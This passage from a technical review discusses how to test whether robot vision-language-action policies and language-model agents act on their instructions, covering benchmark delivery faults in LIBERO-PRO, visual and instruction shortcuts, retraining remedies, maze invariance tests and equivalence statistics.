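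With clean instructions, a policy called Fast-WAM gained 19.3 percentage points, while another, NowWAM, didn't change. The correction also reversed the order of the top two policies in one comparison, moving Clémente and colleagues' largest model from 2.1 points behind NowWAM to 1.8 points ahead. Policies built on vision-language models moved by at most 1.4 points. Fei and colleagues tested a policy of that type, so the fault probably had little effect on their finding about pairs of disturbances.

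Repairing such a fault can introduce a new one. An earlier group had noticed the appended settings and replaced the instructions with annotations from the task files. According to Clémente and colleagues, most of these annotations were paraphrases, so the wording still differed from what the policies had learned. *ELMO* (2026) describes a more careful repair, which restores the exact training instruction except in variants meant to test new wording. To measure a repair's effect, the tester should run the same policy with and without it. *GenPA* (2026) warns against comparing its cleaned-up results directly with published ones, because the model versions and settings may differ too.

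The task must also remain solvable. One set of tests in LIBERO-PRO shifts the target object by 7 to 35 cm. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) found in *RageVLA* that at 35 cm along one axis, the object started beyond the arm's reach in five of ten tasks. Along the other axis, the test files moved the destination basket off the table in four tasks, and a fifth file would not load. Their own policy, RageVLA, succeeded in 44.5% of all runs at 35 cm along the first axis but in 83% of those they judged feasible.

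A control that attempts the task gives better evidence of feasibility than a distance limit does. The policy succeeded in 44.5% of the 200 runs, which is 89 runs, but 83% of the 100 feasible runs is only 83. It therefore seems to have succeeded in six runs that were classed as infeasible. Singh and Kanjilal had ruled out any object more than 0.855 m from the robot's base, and the arm can apparently reach slightly further.

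Even when both goals are possible, one may be harder. Suppose a robot always goes for the requested object, but succeeds in lifting a box 95% of the time and a slippery bottle 50% of the time. Changing the request from the box to the bottle would cut its success rate by 45 percentage points, even though it followed the instructions each time. The tester can choose targets that a control handles equally well, or record which object the robot tries to pick up, as Li and colleagues did with their coloured blocks. Zhou and colleagues also restrict new tasks to objects and actions from the training set, which removes one source of unequal difficulty but not all.

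Finally, the agent has to be able to perceive the change. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they made training data by mirroring scenes from front to back, so that the same instruction required a different movement. A policy trained on the originals and mirror images together had a 24% success rate on ordinary tasks, compared with 94% without the mirrored scenes. They attribute the drop to the main landmarks staying in similar parts of the camera image, which meant the policy had to learn different movements for scenes it could hardly tell apart. Mirroring from left to right moved the landmarks visibly, and the success rate stayed at 93%. Tests have the same requirement. If a new target is hidden behind a box, a robot may fail to find it even if it follows instructions perfectly.

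### Using language models to make and check the changes

Checking thousands of changes by hand is slow, so *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) automates the work for language-model agents that carry out office tasks. Its pipeline can alter the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier conversation or the descriptions of the available tools. In any of these, it can remove information, add irrelevant information or introduce an error, which gives 12 families of changes.

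One language model chooses the place and kind of edit, and then drafts it with the help of examples. If the edit removes something the agent needs, the pipeline also arranges for a simulated user to supply it when asked. A separate verifier model compares the original with the edited version and applies four checks:

- Only the chosen component has changed, and the others are identical byte for byte.
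- The agent still has the same goal, and the same answer is still correct.
- At least one route to that answer remains.
- The task still runs.

If an edit fails a check, the pipeline rejects it and generates another. It also runs the original benchmark's own validation software, if there is any.

In one task, the agent has to calculate how much value an acquisition adds to a company. The buyer trades at 17.1 times earnings and pays 4.5 times earnings for a business that earns $466 million, so the answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. The edit deletes the 17.1 figure from the notes of an earlier conversation. The agent can still solve the task because the figure appears twice in a slide deck it can open, and it can also ask the user.

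The verifier's hardest check is probably whether the goal has stayed the same, because an error in a user's request can look just like a new request. One of Xu and colleagues' illustrations of an "incorrect" request changes the destination branch for some code from "main" to "release". An agent that sees only the altered request would reasonably use "release", but a grader that still expects "main" would mark it wrong. By the pipeline's own rule, the verifier should reject this edit, but it could wrongly accept the change of goal as noise. The example is schematic, and the instructions for generating edits forbid such changes, so this may not have occurred in the actual tests.

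The verifier also has instructions not to rate difficulty, so nothing in the pipeline ensures that the edited task is as easy as the original. It judges solvability by reading, although a successful run would be stronger evidence. If it comes from the same family as the model that wrote the edit, it may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Xu and colleagues give no error rate for the verifier, but people could estimate one by checking a random sample of the edits it accepted and rejected.

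Model-written paraphrases carry the same risk. Singh and Kanjilal had a language model write 20 paraphrases of each LIBERO instruction, and some of the paraphrases for six of the 130 tasks changed the instruction's meaning. They were used as training data, where a few bad examples may do little damage. In a test of nuisance invariance, each faulty paraphrase would change the goal while being labelled as a nuisance change.

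Even a perfect verifier would miss a change that failed to reach the agent, because it checks the edited task and not the input the agent receives.

### How LIBERO-PRO delivered the wrong instruction

Each LIBERO-PRO task has a file that contains the scene, the instruction and the success condition. The benchmark creates a new task by rewriting both the instruction and the success condition in that file. But as Chen and colleagues explain, the released evaluation code took the instruction from the file's name, which had not changed, so the policy received the old instruction while the simulator scored it on the new task.

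| Change | Instruction in the file | Instruction the policy received | Task the simulator scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | new wording | old wording | original |
| New task | new request | old request | new |
| New appearance or swapped positions | original | original | original |

Suppose a tester changes the request from putting a bowl on the cabinet to putting a plate there, but the robot still receives the old request. An obedient robot puts the bowl on the cabinet and fails. A robot that ignores instructions and always moves the bowl does the same, so the tester couldn't distinguish the two from videos or success rates.

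The value of G changed in the tester's records but not at the agent's input. The agent's chance of reaching any given target was therefore the same under both recorded goals, so its measured goal sensitivity had to be zero. Paraphrases didn't reach the agent either, which made every agent look perfectly robust to them. Any competent policy tested with this code would have shown the same pattern as a memorizing policy, which handles rewordings but ignores new requests.

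The fault affected only the paraphrase and new-task results. The tests with new appearances and swapped positions use the original instruction, so the file name supplied the correct instruction.

The benchmark's maintainers acknowledged the problem and recommended reading the instruction from the file's contents. Chen and colleagues did this for the two affected kinds of test and did not change the success conditions. For the other tests, they kept the instruction from the file name because the demonstrations used that wording. Switching every test to a different source could have changed the wording in tests where it should have stayed the same, as happened with LIBERO-Plus.

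Correcting the instructions greatly raised π0.5's measured success on new tasks. Its average on the public leaderboard was 1%. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent re-run, posted in the benchmark's issue tracker, that averaged 4% with instructions from the file name and 26% with the correct ones. Chen and colleagues' corrected runs also average about 26%, and the two sets of results agree to within about a percentage point on each of the benchmark's four groups of tasks. Since π0.5 succeeds on about 96% of the original tasks, it still has serious trouble with new requests, but the wrong instructions had made it look almost completely unresponsive to them.

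Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instructions the policies received for each leaderboard entry. The re-run of π0.5 with the faulty instructions scored 0.54 overall, close to the leaderboard's 0.53, which suggests that this entry was affected. The correction also changes the lead they can claim for RageVLA, which averages 52% on new tasks, from 51 points over the leaderboard figure to 26 over the corrected one.

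*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), from October, still uses the old numbers. It lists π0.5 at 1% or 2% on each group of new tasks, copying those scores from an earlier paper, and reports 31% to 58% for its own policy.

### Were the meaningless instructions delivered?

Zhou and colleagues also reported that policies moved in nearly the same way when nonsense replaced the instruction. It is unclear whether the same fault affected this result, because they present it as an example of similar trajectories and don't explain how the nonsense reached the policy. If they wrote it into the task file and ran the released code, the policy would have received the original instruction, which would be enough to explain why its movements stayed the same. If they passed the nonsense straight to the policy, the fault did not affect the result.

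Other experiments give reason not to generalize from Zhou and colleagues' example. The random sentences that disrupted GR00T N1.7 in Jiang and colleagues' tests also lowered the success of the three other policies, on every group of LIBERO tasks. Random sentences differ from strings of meaningless characters, and a different policy might react differently. But the strings that LIBERO-Plus appended by accident were close to meaningless, and they hurt some policies badly while leaving others unharmed. Until someone repeats the example with a record of the text that reached the policy, it is weak evidence that policies ignore their instructions.

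### Checking delivery and running a positive control

The simplest way to check that a change reached the agent is to record what enters the model in each run and compare the records. Changing the goal should alter the recorded instruction as intended and leave the first camera image identical, while changing the lighting should alter the images and leave the instruction identical. This comparison would have exposed the faults in both LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus after a single pair of runs.

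The record should come from as close to the model as possible, since a change can get lost on the way. RageVLA, for instance, converts known instructions into lists of numbers once and stores them, so a lookup mistake could deliver the wrong instruction even if the text log was correct. In other systems, the change has no way to get through. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* excluded one policy from its main comparison because that policy's interface converts each instruction into the number of a known LIBERO task. New wording cannot reach the part that controls the robot, so unchanged behavior would not show that the policy is robust to wording.

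Results that match the unaltered test too closely are another reason to check the records. If a policy moves identically in two runs meant to test different requests, with the same starting state and random seed, it may be ignoring the request or may have received the same one twice.

A positive control tests every step from the edited file to the final score. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that finds the target object's name in the delivered instruction, gets the object's exact position from the simulator and runs a scripted pick-and-place. On new tasks in LIBERO-Object, this oracle succeeded in 90 of 100 runs, while π0.5 succeeded in 11%. With the faulty code, the oracle would have read the old instruction, fetched the old object and failed almost every time. Its success shows that the new request arrived, that the arm could carry it out and that the simulator registered the result.

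But the oracle doesn't use a camera, so it can't be used to check that the new target was visible. RageVLA locates objects in camera images, and it succeeded on 96% of the same group of new tasks, with instructions read from the file's contents. Together, the two controls make it hard to attribute π0.5's 11% success rate to a problem with the test. They don't validate the rest of the benchmark. On new tasks in LIBERO-Goal, another of the four groups, RageVLA succeeded on only 20%, about the same as π0.5, so that group needs its own control.

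## Testing sensitivity: a new goal in the same scene

Once a tester knows that a new request reaches the agent, they can test whether the agent acts on it. For a robot, the cleanest test is to set up the same scene twice and change only the object that the instruction names. Several groups ran this test in 2026, and most of the policies kept reaching for the object that training had paired with the scene.

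### Why success on the original task proves little

Most of these policies are vision-language-action models. Developers make one by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text to answer questions about pictures, and training it further on robot demonstrations to output movements. In π0.5, the vision-language part processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, refines random noise over several steps into a short sequence of movements. The version that Zhang and colleagues ran planned ten movements at a time, carried out five and then planned again from new images.

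Training pushes the policy to copy the demonstrator's movements, but it doesn't check which input the policy used to work them out. In most of LIBERO, either input would do. Chen and colleagues express this in terms of entropy, with T standing for the task:

H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0 and H(T | s) ≈ 0

The instruction ℓ and the scene s each nearly always identify the task, so success on a trained task can't show which of them the policy used. The exception is LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them.

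Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, left the instruction empty to measure how often a policy could succeed from the scene alone. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of LIBERO's tasks, π0.5 completed 51.7%, and π0 completed 18.5%. With instructions, all three succeed 94% to 97% of the time. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 fell to 10.0% and 10.2% without an instruction, about what a policy would score by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time.

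### Naming another object

Jiang and colleagues kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed, and replaced the target's name with the name of every other movable object on the table, one at a time. For example, a request to put the ketchup in the basket might become a request to put the milk there. The new object was always visible and within reach, and it had appeared in the policies' training.

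In simulation, they tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA. World-action models also learn to predict how the scene will change. They then ran the two vision-language-action models on real robots in six scenes. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot clearly went for each object, and the percentage in which it completed the task with that object.

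| Setting and policy | Went for new object | Completed with new object | Went for old object | Completed with old object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation, Fast-WAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

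These figures set an upper bound on goal sensitivity for the old object. π0.5 went for that object in 86.5% of the simulated runs with a different request, so its score is at most 0.135, which it would reach only if it always went for the object on request. The bound for the other three policies is below 0.04. The two world-action models did no better than GR00T N1.7, so learning to predict the scene evidently didn't help.

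The policies may have the skill to do what the new instruction requires. When π0.5 went for the new object in simulation, it usually completed the task (11.5 of 13.0 percentage points). *Ground, Guide, Act* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a controller with perfect information move the open gripper to a point above the correct object and then hand control back to the policy. On new requests, this raised the share of runs in which π0.5 lifted the correct object from 40.0% to 91.5%, so grasping was rarely the problem. Because the controller both chose the object and moved the gripper to it, the experiment doesn't show whether the policy had been choosing the wrong object or failing to reach the right one.

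Another of their comparisons does bear on the choice. In the same LIBERO-Object scenes, OpenVLA-OFT lifted the old object in 45 of 50 runs with an empty instruction and in 47 of 50 runs with a request for a different object. It never lifted the requested object.

The same failure occurs outside LIBERO. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether robots act on descriptions of where things are, a baseline policy met the strict success criterion in 27.9% of runs on held-out instances of the benchmark's manipulation tasks. When the layout came from training but the request changed, the success rate was 10.0%, so a familiar layout seems to have made the policy less likely to follow the request. Further training of the underlying vision-language model didn't raise that rate, and the policy still committed to a wrong target in 68.1% of those runs.

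### Random words and empty instructions

Language matters to these policies even though it rarely selects the target. The random sentences that lowered their success in Jiang and colleagues' tests came from templates and word lists, along the lines of "A hollow turtle has been spotted beside the volcano". In a milder version they replaced only the object names with random nouns, such as "trophy" or "cloud". They scored both against the original task. The table sets their results for π0.5 beside those that Fang and colleagues obtained with no instruction at all (percentages of successful runs):

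| LIBERO group | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| Object | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 | 56.6 |
| Goal | 98.0 | 81.5 | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| Long | 92.4 | 94.2 | 78.6 | 71.6 |

Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowers π0.5's success rate about as much as removing the instruction. In most of the runs that still succeed, the policy can probably infer the task from the scene alone, which would explain why so few succeed on LIBERO-Goal. The other three policies also dropped to 12% or less there. The drop varied widely on the other suites, and Fast-WAM still succeeded in 87.0% of runs on LIBERO-Object.

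Replacing the nouns with random ones hurt performance far less, even though it removed the names of the objects to pick up. On three of the four groups, π0.5 seems to need an instruction in roughly the usual form, but not the correct object name. Even on LIBERO-Goal it kept 81.5%, presumably because the verbs and the rest of the sentence were enough to identify the task.

### The LIBERO-CF benchmark

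Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 new but feasible tasks in LIBERO's existing scenes. Some tasks involve objects that were only background during training, and others require long sequences or use objects that were absent from fine-tuning. For each run, they recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, whether it touched the object from the scene's training task, and which of the two tasks, if either, the policy completed.

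| Policy | Touched named object (%) | Touched training object (%) | Completed new task (%) | Completed training task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

Touch is a lenient measure because a single run can count for both the named object and the training object. On the group of background objects, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of runs and the training object in 37.1%. These add up to more than 100%, so it touched both in some runs. Zhang and colleagues later ran π0.5 on three of the benchmark's four groups and counted only the object on which the gripper first closed. π0.5 averaged 17.7% by this measure, compared with 23.8% on the same groups by Fang and colleagues' measure.

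Removing the training object from the table while keeping the instructions the same raised contact with the named object from 39.0% to 64.4% across the three policies, and task success from 20.0% to 40.0%. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the training object draws the arm towards it. Any policy would gain something from having one fewer wrong object to choose, but the increases for OpenVLA-OFT (6.8% to 31.9%) and π0.5 (39.3% to 68.5%) seem too large for that alone to explain.

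π0.5 was trained on a real robot arm in a scene with three identical white cups, using 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one for each of the others. It then touched the correct cup in 20% of runs when asked for the left cup and 30% when asked for the right. All three cups need the same grasp, so the difference in skill between the requests should have been small.

### What the robot does instead

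A success rate of 10% says little about the other 90%. Chen and colleagues looked at both. They ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-PRO's four groups of tasks, with 500 episodes for each policy, group and kind of change, after correcting the fault that had delivered the old instructions. These are the success rates averaged over the four groups:

| Policy | Original (%) | Paraphrase (%) | New appearance (%) | Swapped positions (%) | New task (%) |
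|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 87.0 | 27.1 | 25.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 77.4 | 0.9 | 20.2 |

Both policies coped with changes that left the familiar movement valid and failed when that movement no longer worked. Results varied around the averages, with π0.5 succeeding on 53.0% of new tasks in the Spatial group but only 11.0% in the Object group. Jiang and colleagues measured a similar 11.5% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object, using their own choice of substitute objects.

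When π0.5 failed in Chen and colleagues' 381 labelled runs, it usually followed a familiar behaviour. This happened in 69% of the runs, including the few that mixed parts of different tasks. The robot did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27%, and moved without a recognizable plan in only 4%. A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the runs and agreed with the first on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91% of them.

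If anything, the 69% is low, because in some of these tests the old behaviour could still be correct, such as when the target had moved by only 10 cm. Without those tests, the familiar share is 87% of 291 runs. GR00T N1.7 followed familiar behaviours in 73% of the same 381 tests, but it collapsed more often, in 13%.

Nine of the runs with π0.5 show how a policy can act skillfully on the wrong object. The researchers kept the instruction the same but swapped the named object with another one, so that the wrong object stood in the usual pickup spot, and then moved that wrong object 10 cm to the side. A policy that replayed stored coordinates would have closed its gripper on empty table, while one that had found the named object would have reached for its new position. In all nine runs, the arm went to the wrong object, adjusted smoothly for the 10 cm shift and picked it up.

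So π0.5 was using its cameras, at least over short distances. It adjusted its reach to the object near the usual spot, whether or not the instruction named that object. In 25 of 30 separate runs, the arm followed the correct object when it was moved by 10 cm. Someone who saw only those runs might reasonably have concluded that the policy had found the object by name.

### Does the scene choose the task, or does the instruction?

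Fang and colleagues blame a visual shortcut, in which the familiar scene selects the task. They describe a policy's choice of action a, given what the camera shows, o, and the instruction ℓ, as

P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o)

The first factor is how likely the action is from the view alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits it. Suppose a scene favours the ketchup over the milk by 100 to 1, because every demonstration there involved ketchup. If a request for milk favours the milk by 20 to 1, the ketchup is still favoured by 5 to 1. The instruction changed the odds, but not enough to change the outcome. *CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a causal version of this explanation, in which the familiar layout opens a second path from the image to the action that bypasses the instruction.

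Chen and colleagues propose instead that the instruction, like the key described earlier, selects a memorized movement, and that vision only adjusts how the arm performs it. The nine runs above fit this explanation, but they also fit a visual shortcut, because the instruction and the rest of the scene both pointed to the usual spot.

To separate the explanations, a tester needs a scene in which they send the arm to different places. Moving the target without changing the request isn't enough:

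| Change | If the scene selects | If the instruction retrieves a movement | If the policy finds the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target moved, same request | target's old place | target's old place | target's new place |
| Same scene, new request | place of the scene's original target | place where the requested object stood in its own training scenes | place where the requested object stands now |

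Zhang and colleagues made both changes on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When the target moved, five of six policies almost always went to its old place, while the sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. When the request named a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the original target's place, as expected if they relied on a visual shortcut. π0 and π0-FAST went to the requested object's usual place, and so did π0.5 in most runs.

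The results with empty instructions support the same division. OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.2% of LIBERO-Object's tasks without any instruction, so it can hardly have needed words to retrieve the movement. π0 completed 26.8%, which makes sense if it uses the instruction to retrieve the movement. π0.5 completed 56.6% and probably relies on both the instruction and the scene.

Results on LIBERO-Goal are further evidence that instructions can retrieve the wrong movement. Its tasks all share one scene, so the scene can't indicate which one to perform. When Chen and colleagues altered several parts of an instruction at once, π0.5 carried out another trained task in 21 of 30 runs. A policy that ignored the words would not be expected to switch tasks when they changed.

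Zhang and colleagues' result for π0.5 is harder to reconcile with that of Jiang and colleagues, who found that the model went for the scene's original target in 86.5% of runs. If the arm had been heading for the requested object's usual place, it should sometimes have reached a third object, but the original target and the requested object together account for 99.5% of runs. The results could both be right if the requested object's usual place was often where the original target now stood. Recording only which object the robot went for would hide this. Differences between the selected scenes or the trained versions of π0.5 could also explain the discrepancy. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by recording the place as well as the object, and by choosing scenes where the candidate places are far apart.

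The distinction has practical consequences, because a remedy for one shortcut can feed the other. Fang and colleagues' remedy is to compute the movement twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a(without) + ω · (a(with) − a(without))

Setting ω to 1 leaves the policy unchanged, and they used 1.5 for π0.5. On LIBERO-CF this raised contact with the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%, or to 46.3% when a separately trained vision-only policy supplied the uninstructed movement. Amplifying the instruction should help if the scene is overriding it. But if the instruction also retrieves an old location, amplifying it should pull the arm towards that location, and Zhang and colleagues found a case of this. When they moved the alphabet soup, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 runs normally and in 5 of 50 with the amplified instruction. Most of the time it closed on the butter,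 which now stood in the soup's old place. The same method helped with the orange juice. Neither explanation covers every policy, and for π0.5 the two shortcuts seem to operate together. The later discussion of internal states covers experiments to find these shortcuts inside the model.

### Can retraining repair it?

A policy can succeed in training without locating the object if the instruction alone is enough to determine the right movement. Chen and colleagues therefore retrained π0.5 on mirrored or shifted scenes, in which the same instruction requires different movements. To make the demonstrations, they transformed the arm's path to match the new layout, replayed it in the simulator and kept the successful attempts. They also used each original demonstration and its altered counterpart in the same model update.

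The comparison policy had the same number of training steps, the same batch size and the same frozen language model. Averages over three training runs each were as follows:

| LIBERO group | Swapped positions, standard (%) | Swapped positions, retrained (%) | New task, standard (%) | New task, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7 | 74.4 | 22.3 | 22.1 |
| Object | 38.3 | 70.8 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
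| Goal | 41.3 | 55.5 | 20.6 | 35.7 |
| Long | 12.7 | 34.7 | 19.5 | 22.5 |
| Average | 36 | 59 | 21 | 28 |

Most of the improvement with swapped positions came from the extra scenes, which raised the average to 56% even without the paired updates. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues used all of the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them, success with swapped positions hardly changed on three groups and fell on the fourth. A round of reinforcement learning on the original tasks also changed each of the standard policy's swapped-position and new-task scores by no more than 4 points.

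They repeated the experiment on a real UR5e robot arm, training each policy on 400 demonstrations. The standard policy was trained on 100 demonstrations for each of four objects, all in one layout. The retrained policy was trained on 25 per object in each of four layouts. With the objects and the box in positions absent from both policies' training data, the standard policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the retrained policy in 35 of 40.

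The standard policy's other results show why testing goal sensitivity alone isn't enough. In its training layout, it put the requested object in the box in all 40 trials. All four objects were on the table each time, so it couldn't have picked the right one from the scene alone, and it would have scored perfectly on a test that changed only the request. But when two cans swapped places, it succeeded in only 4 of 20 trials, even though both places were familiar. It had apparently learned to go to a particular place for each name. Versions of the retrained policy that had never seen the swapped layout succeeded in 20 of 20 trials.

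Retraining helped much less with changes of goal, which were the original problem, than with changes of situation such as a moved object. The average for new tasks rose by only 7 points, and on the Spatial group it didn't rise at all. The runs in that group suggest why. When the instruction named a new destination, the official π0.5 completed the original placement in 29 of 30 runs, and the retrained policy did so in 3 of 30. When the instruction named a new object, both policies still picked up the black bowl. Every training instruction in the Spatial group names that bowl, and the altered scenes only moved it around, so the policy couldn't learn from that group's data that the object's name mattered.

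Another repair pairs demonstrated movements with the wrong instruction. In *CounterAlign*, Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) used these pairs as examples of what not to do when training a reward model to score how well a movement fits its instruction. They then used reinforcement learning on the stored data to favour movements with higher scores. Averaged over LIBERO-PRO's four groups, success on new tasks rose from about 25% for π0.5 to 41%, and success with changed positions rose from about 27% to 41%. On LIBERO-Goal's new tasks, it rose from 17% to 46%. The average gain on new tasks is more than twice the 7 points that Chen and colleagues obtained, while the gain on positions is smaller than theirs. The two teams trained their policies differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that a policy learns the distinctions its training requires.

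The most direct remedy is to demonstrate the alternative requests in the same scene. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and zero, one or two of each alternative. Across four alternative tasks with ten trials each, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each and 22 with two. Two demonstrations were enough to offset much of the tenfold imbalance. But a request demonstrated in a scene is no longer new there, so a tester who wants to know whether the policy follows instructions in general has to leave some requests out of the training demonstrations.

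## Testing invariance: changes that should leave the outcome alone

Besides changing the goal, a crossed test requires the tester to hold the goal fixed, change something else and check that the agent still brings about the same outcome. This invariance is harder to establish than an effect of the goal, because the tester hopes to find no difference, and an experiment too small to detect one will also show none.

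Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that had to find its way through mazes made of text. Each symbol stands for a wall, an open square, the agent or the goal. The model sees the whole grid, has instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and chooses one move at a time. There were 300 mazes, ten for each combination of five sizes and six densities of walls, and ten runs on each. A run failed if it took more than one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route. (Later sections take up the maps that they decoded from the model's internal states and their attempts to patch those states.)

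The model made more mistakes on harder mazes. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on grids without inner walls to 66.6% on the densest. A change that also makes the maze harder would therefore lower the model's score even if the model had no bias, so Arghal and colleagues looked for changes that keep the difficulty the same.

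### Turning the maze around

The invariance tests used four changes to the maze: reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it (turning its rows into columns) and swapping the agent's starting square with the goal. All four preserve the maze's size, the density of its walls and the length of the shortest route.

The maze's layout is a situational input, not a nuisance in the strict sense, because the agent has to move differently after any of these changes. In a left-right mirror image, every step to the right becomes a step to the left, so an agent that repeated its old moves would walk into walls. The target is still the square marked as the goal, and the agent should do as well as before compared with the best route through the new maze.

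The technical term for this is equivariance. A policy is equivariant if transforming the situation transforms its actions in the same way, whereas an invariant quantity doesn't change at all. Write s for the situation, τ for a transformation such as a reflection, π\*(s) for the best action and V\*(s) for the best total reward that any policy can expect. If τ preserves both the rewards and the rules of movement, then

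π\*(τs) = τπ\*(s) and V\*(τs) = V\*(s)

*SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the result for policies, and *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives both. This theorem doesn't cover swapping the start and goal, because the swap moves the reward. But the agent can walk any route in either direction, so the best route after the swap is the old one in reverse.

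The equations describe an ideal agent, and a language model may not behave like one. Transposing a text grid turns horizontal corridors, whose squares are next to each other in the text, into vertical ones, whose squares are a whole line apart. This could plausibly make the corridors harder for the model to follow.

Arghal and colleagues compared each maze with its transformed version using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if there is no true difference:

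| Transformation | Success rate, p | Success rate, effect size | Optimal moves, p | Optimal moves, effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.582 | 0.059 | 0.784 | 0.022 |
| Rotation | 0.311 | 0.103 | 0.838 | 0.016 |
| Start and goal swapped | 0.391 | 0.085 | 0.179 | 0.109 |
| Transposition | 0.949 | 0.006 | 0.602 | 0.042 |

All the p-values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Arghal and colleagues conclude that task-relevant information drives the agent's behaviour, rather than incidental properties of particular grids.

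That conclusion may be right, but this comparison can miss a serious bias. Imagine an agent that can reach only goals to its right. It succeeds on about half of random mazes. Mirroring the mazes turns every success into a failure and every failure into a success, so its success rate is still about half and the signed-rank test detects no difference. The same cancellation happens for any agent, however biased, if the maze generator is as likely to produce a maze as its mirror image. How much this weakens the result depends on where the starts and goals were. If both were random, the average difference would be close to zero whatever the agent did, but if the agent always started in the same corner, the test could have detected this kind of bias.

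The tester can easily avoid this problem by sorting the mazes by direction before comparing them, with goals to the right in one group and goals to the left in another. Alternatively, the tester can measure how much each maze's score changes, ignoring the sign, and compare that with the change between two batches of runs on the same unaltered maze. This baseline is necessary because the model chooses its moves partly at random, so its score varies slightly even when the maze stays the same.

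Cancellation on this scale occurs in practice. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong between the first version and the second, and 8.5% went from wrong to right. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons from public records. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the two models got different items right.

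### What it takes to show that nothing changed

Even without cancellation, a p-value above 0.05 doesn't establish invariance. The data would be unsurprising if there were no difference, but they might also be unsurprising if there were a substantial one. The mistake is common. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

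Suppose a delivery robot reaches the right room in 90 of 100 runs on a white floor and in 90 of 100 on a black one. The observed difference is zero, but its standard error is

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 0.042

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times as far, or about 8 points, in either direction. The black floor could be costing the robot 8 successes in every 100 runs, and this experiment would not rule it out.

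No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, so an equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin m that the tester chose beforehand. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for the hypothesis that the black floor lowers success by m or more and one for the hypothesis that it raises success by m or more. If the tester can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they can treat the two floors as equivalent within the margin. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that this gives the same decision as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

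In the example, the 90% interval runs from about −7 to +7 points, so the robot passes with a margin of 10 points and fails with a margin of 3. Lakens's formula gives the number of runs needed on each floor:

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / m²

Here σ² is the variance of a single run, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The value z₁ = 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The value z₂ = 1.282 comes from the tester's wish for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero. That leaves a 20% chance of failing, which the formula splits between the two tests. For a margin of 3 points,

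n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.09 / 0.03² ≈ 1,713

so the tester needs about 1,700 runs per floor, or 3,400 in all. The number depends on the square of the margin. A 10-point margin takes about 155 runs per floor, and a 1-point margin takes about 15,400. If the black floor really does cost the robot one point, showing that the cost is below 3 points takes about 2,800 runs per floor instead of 1,700.

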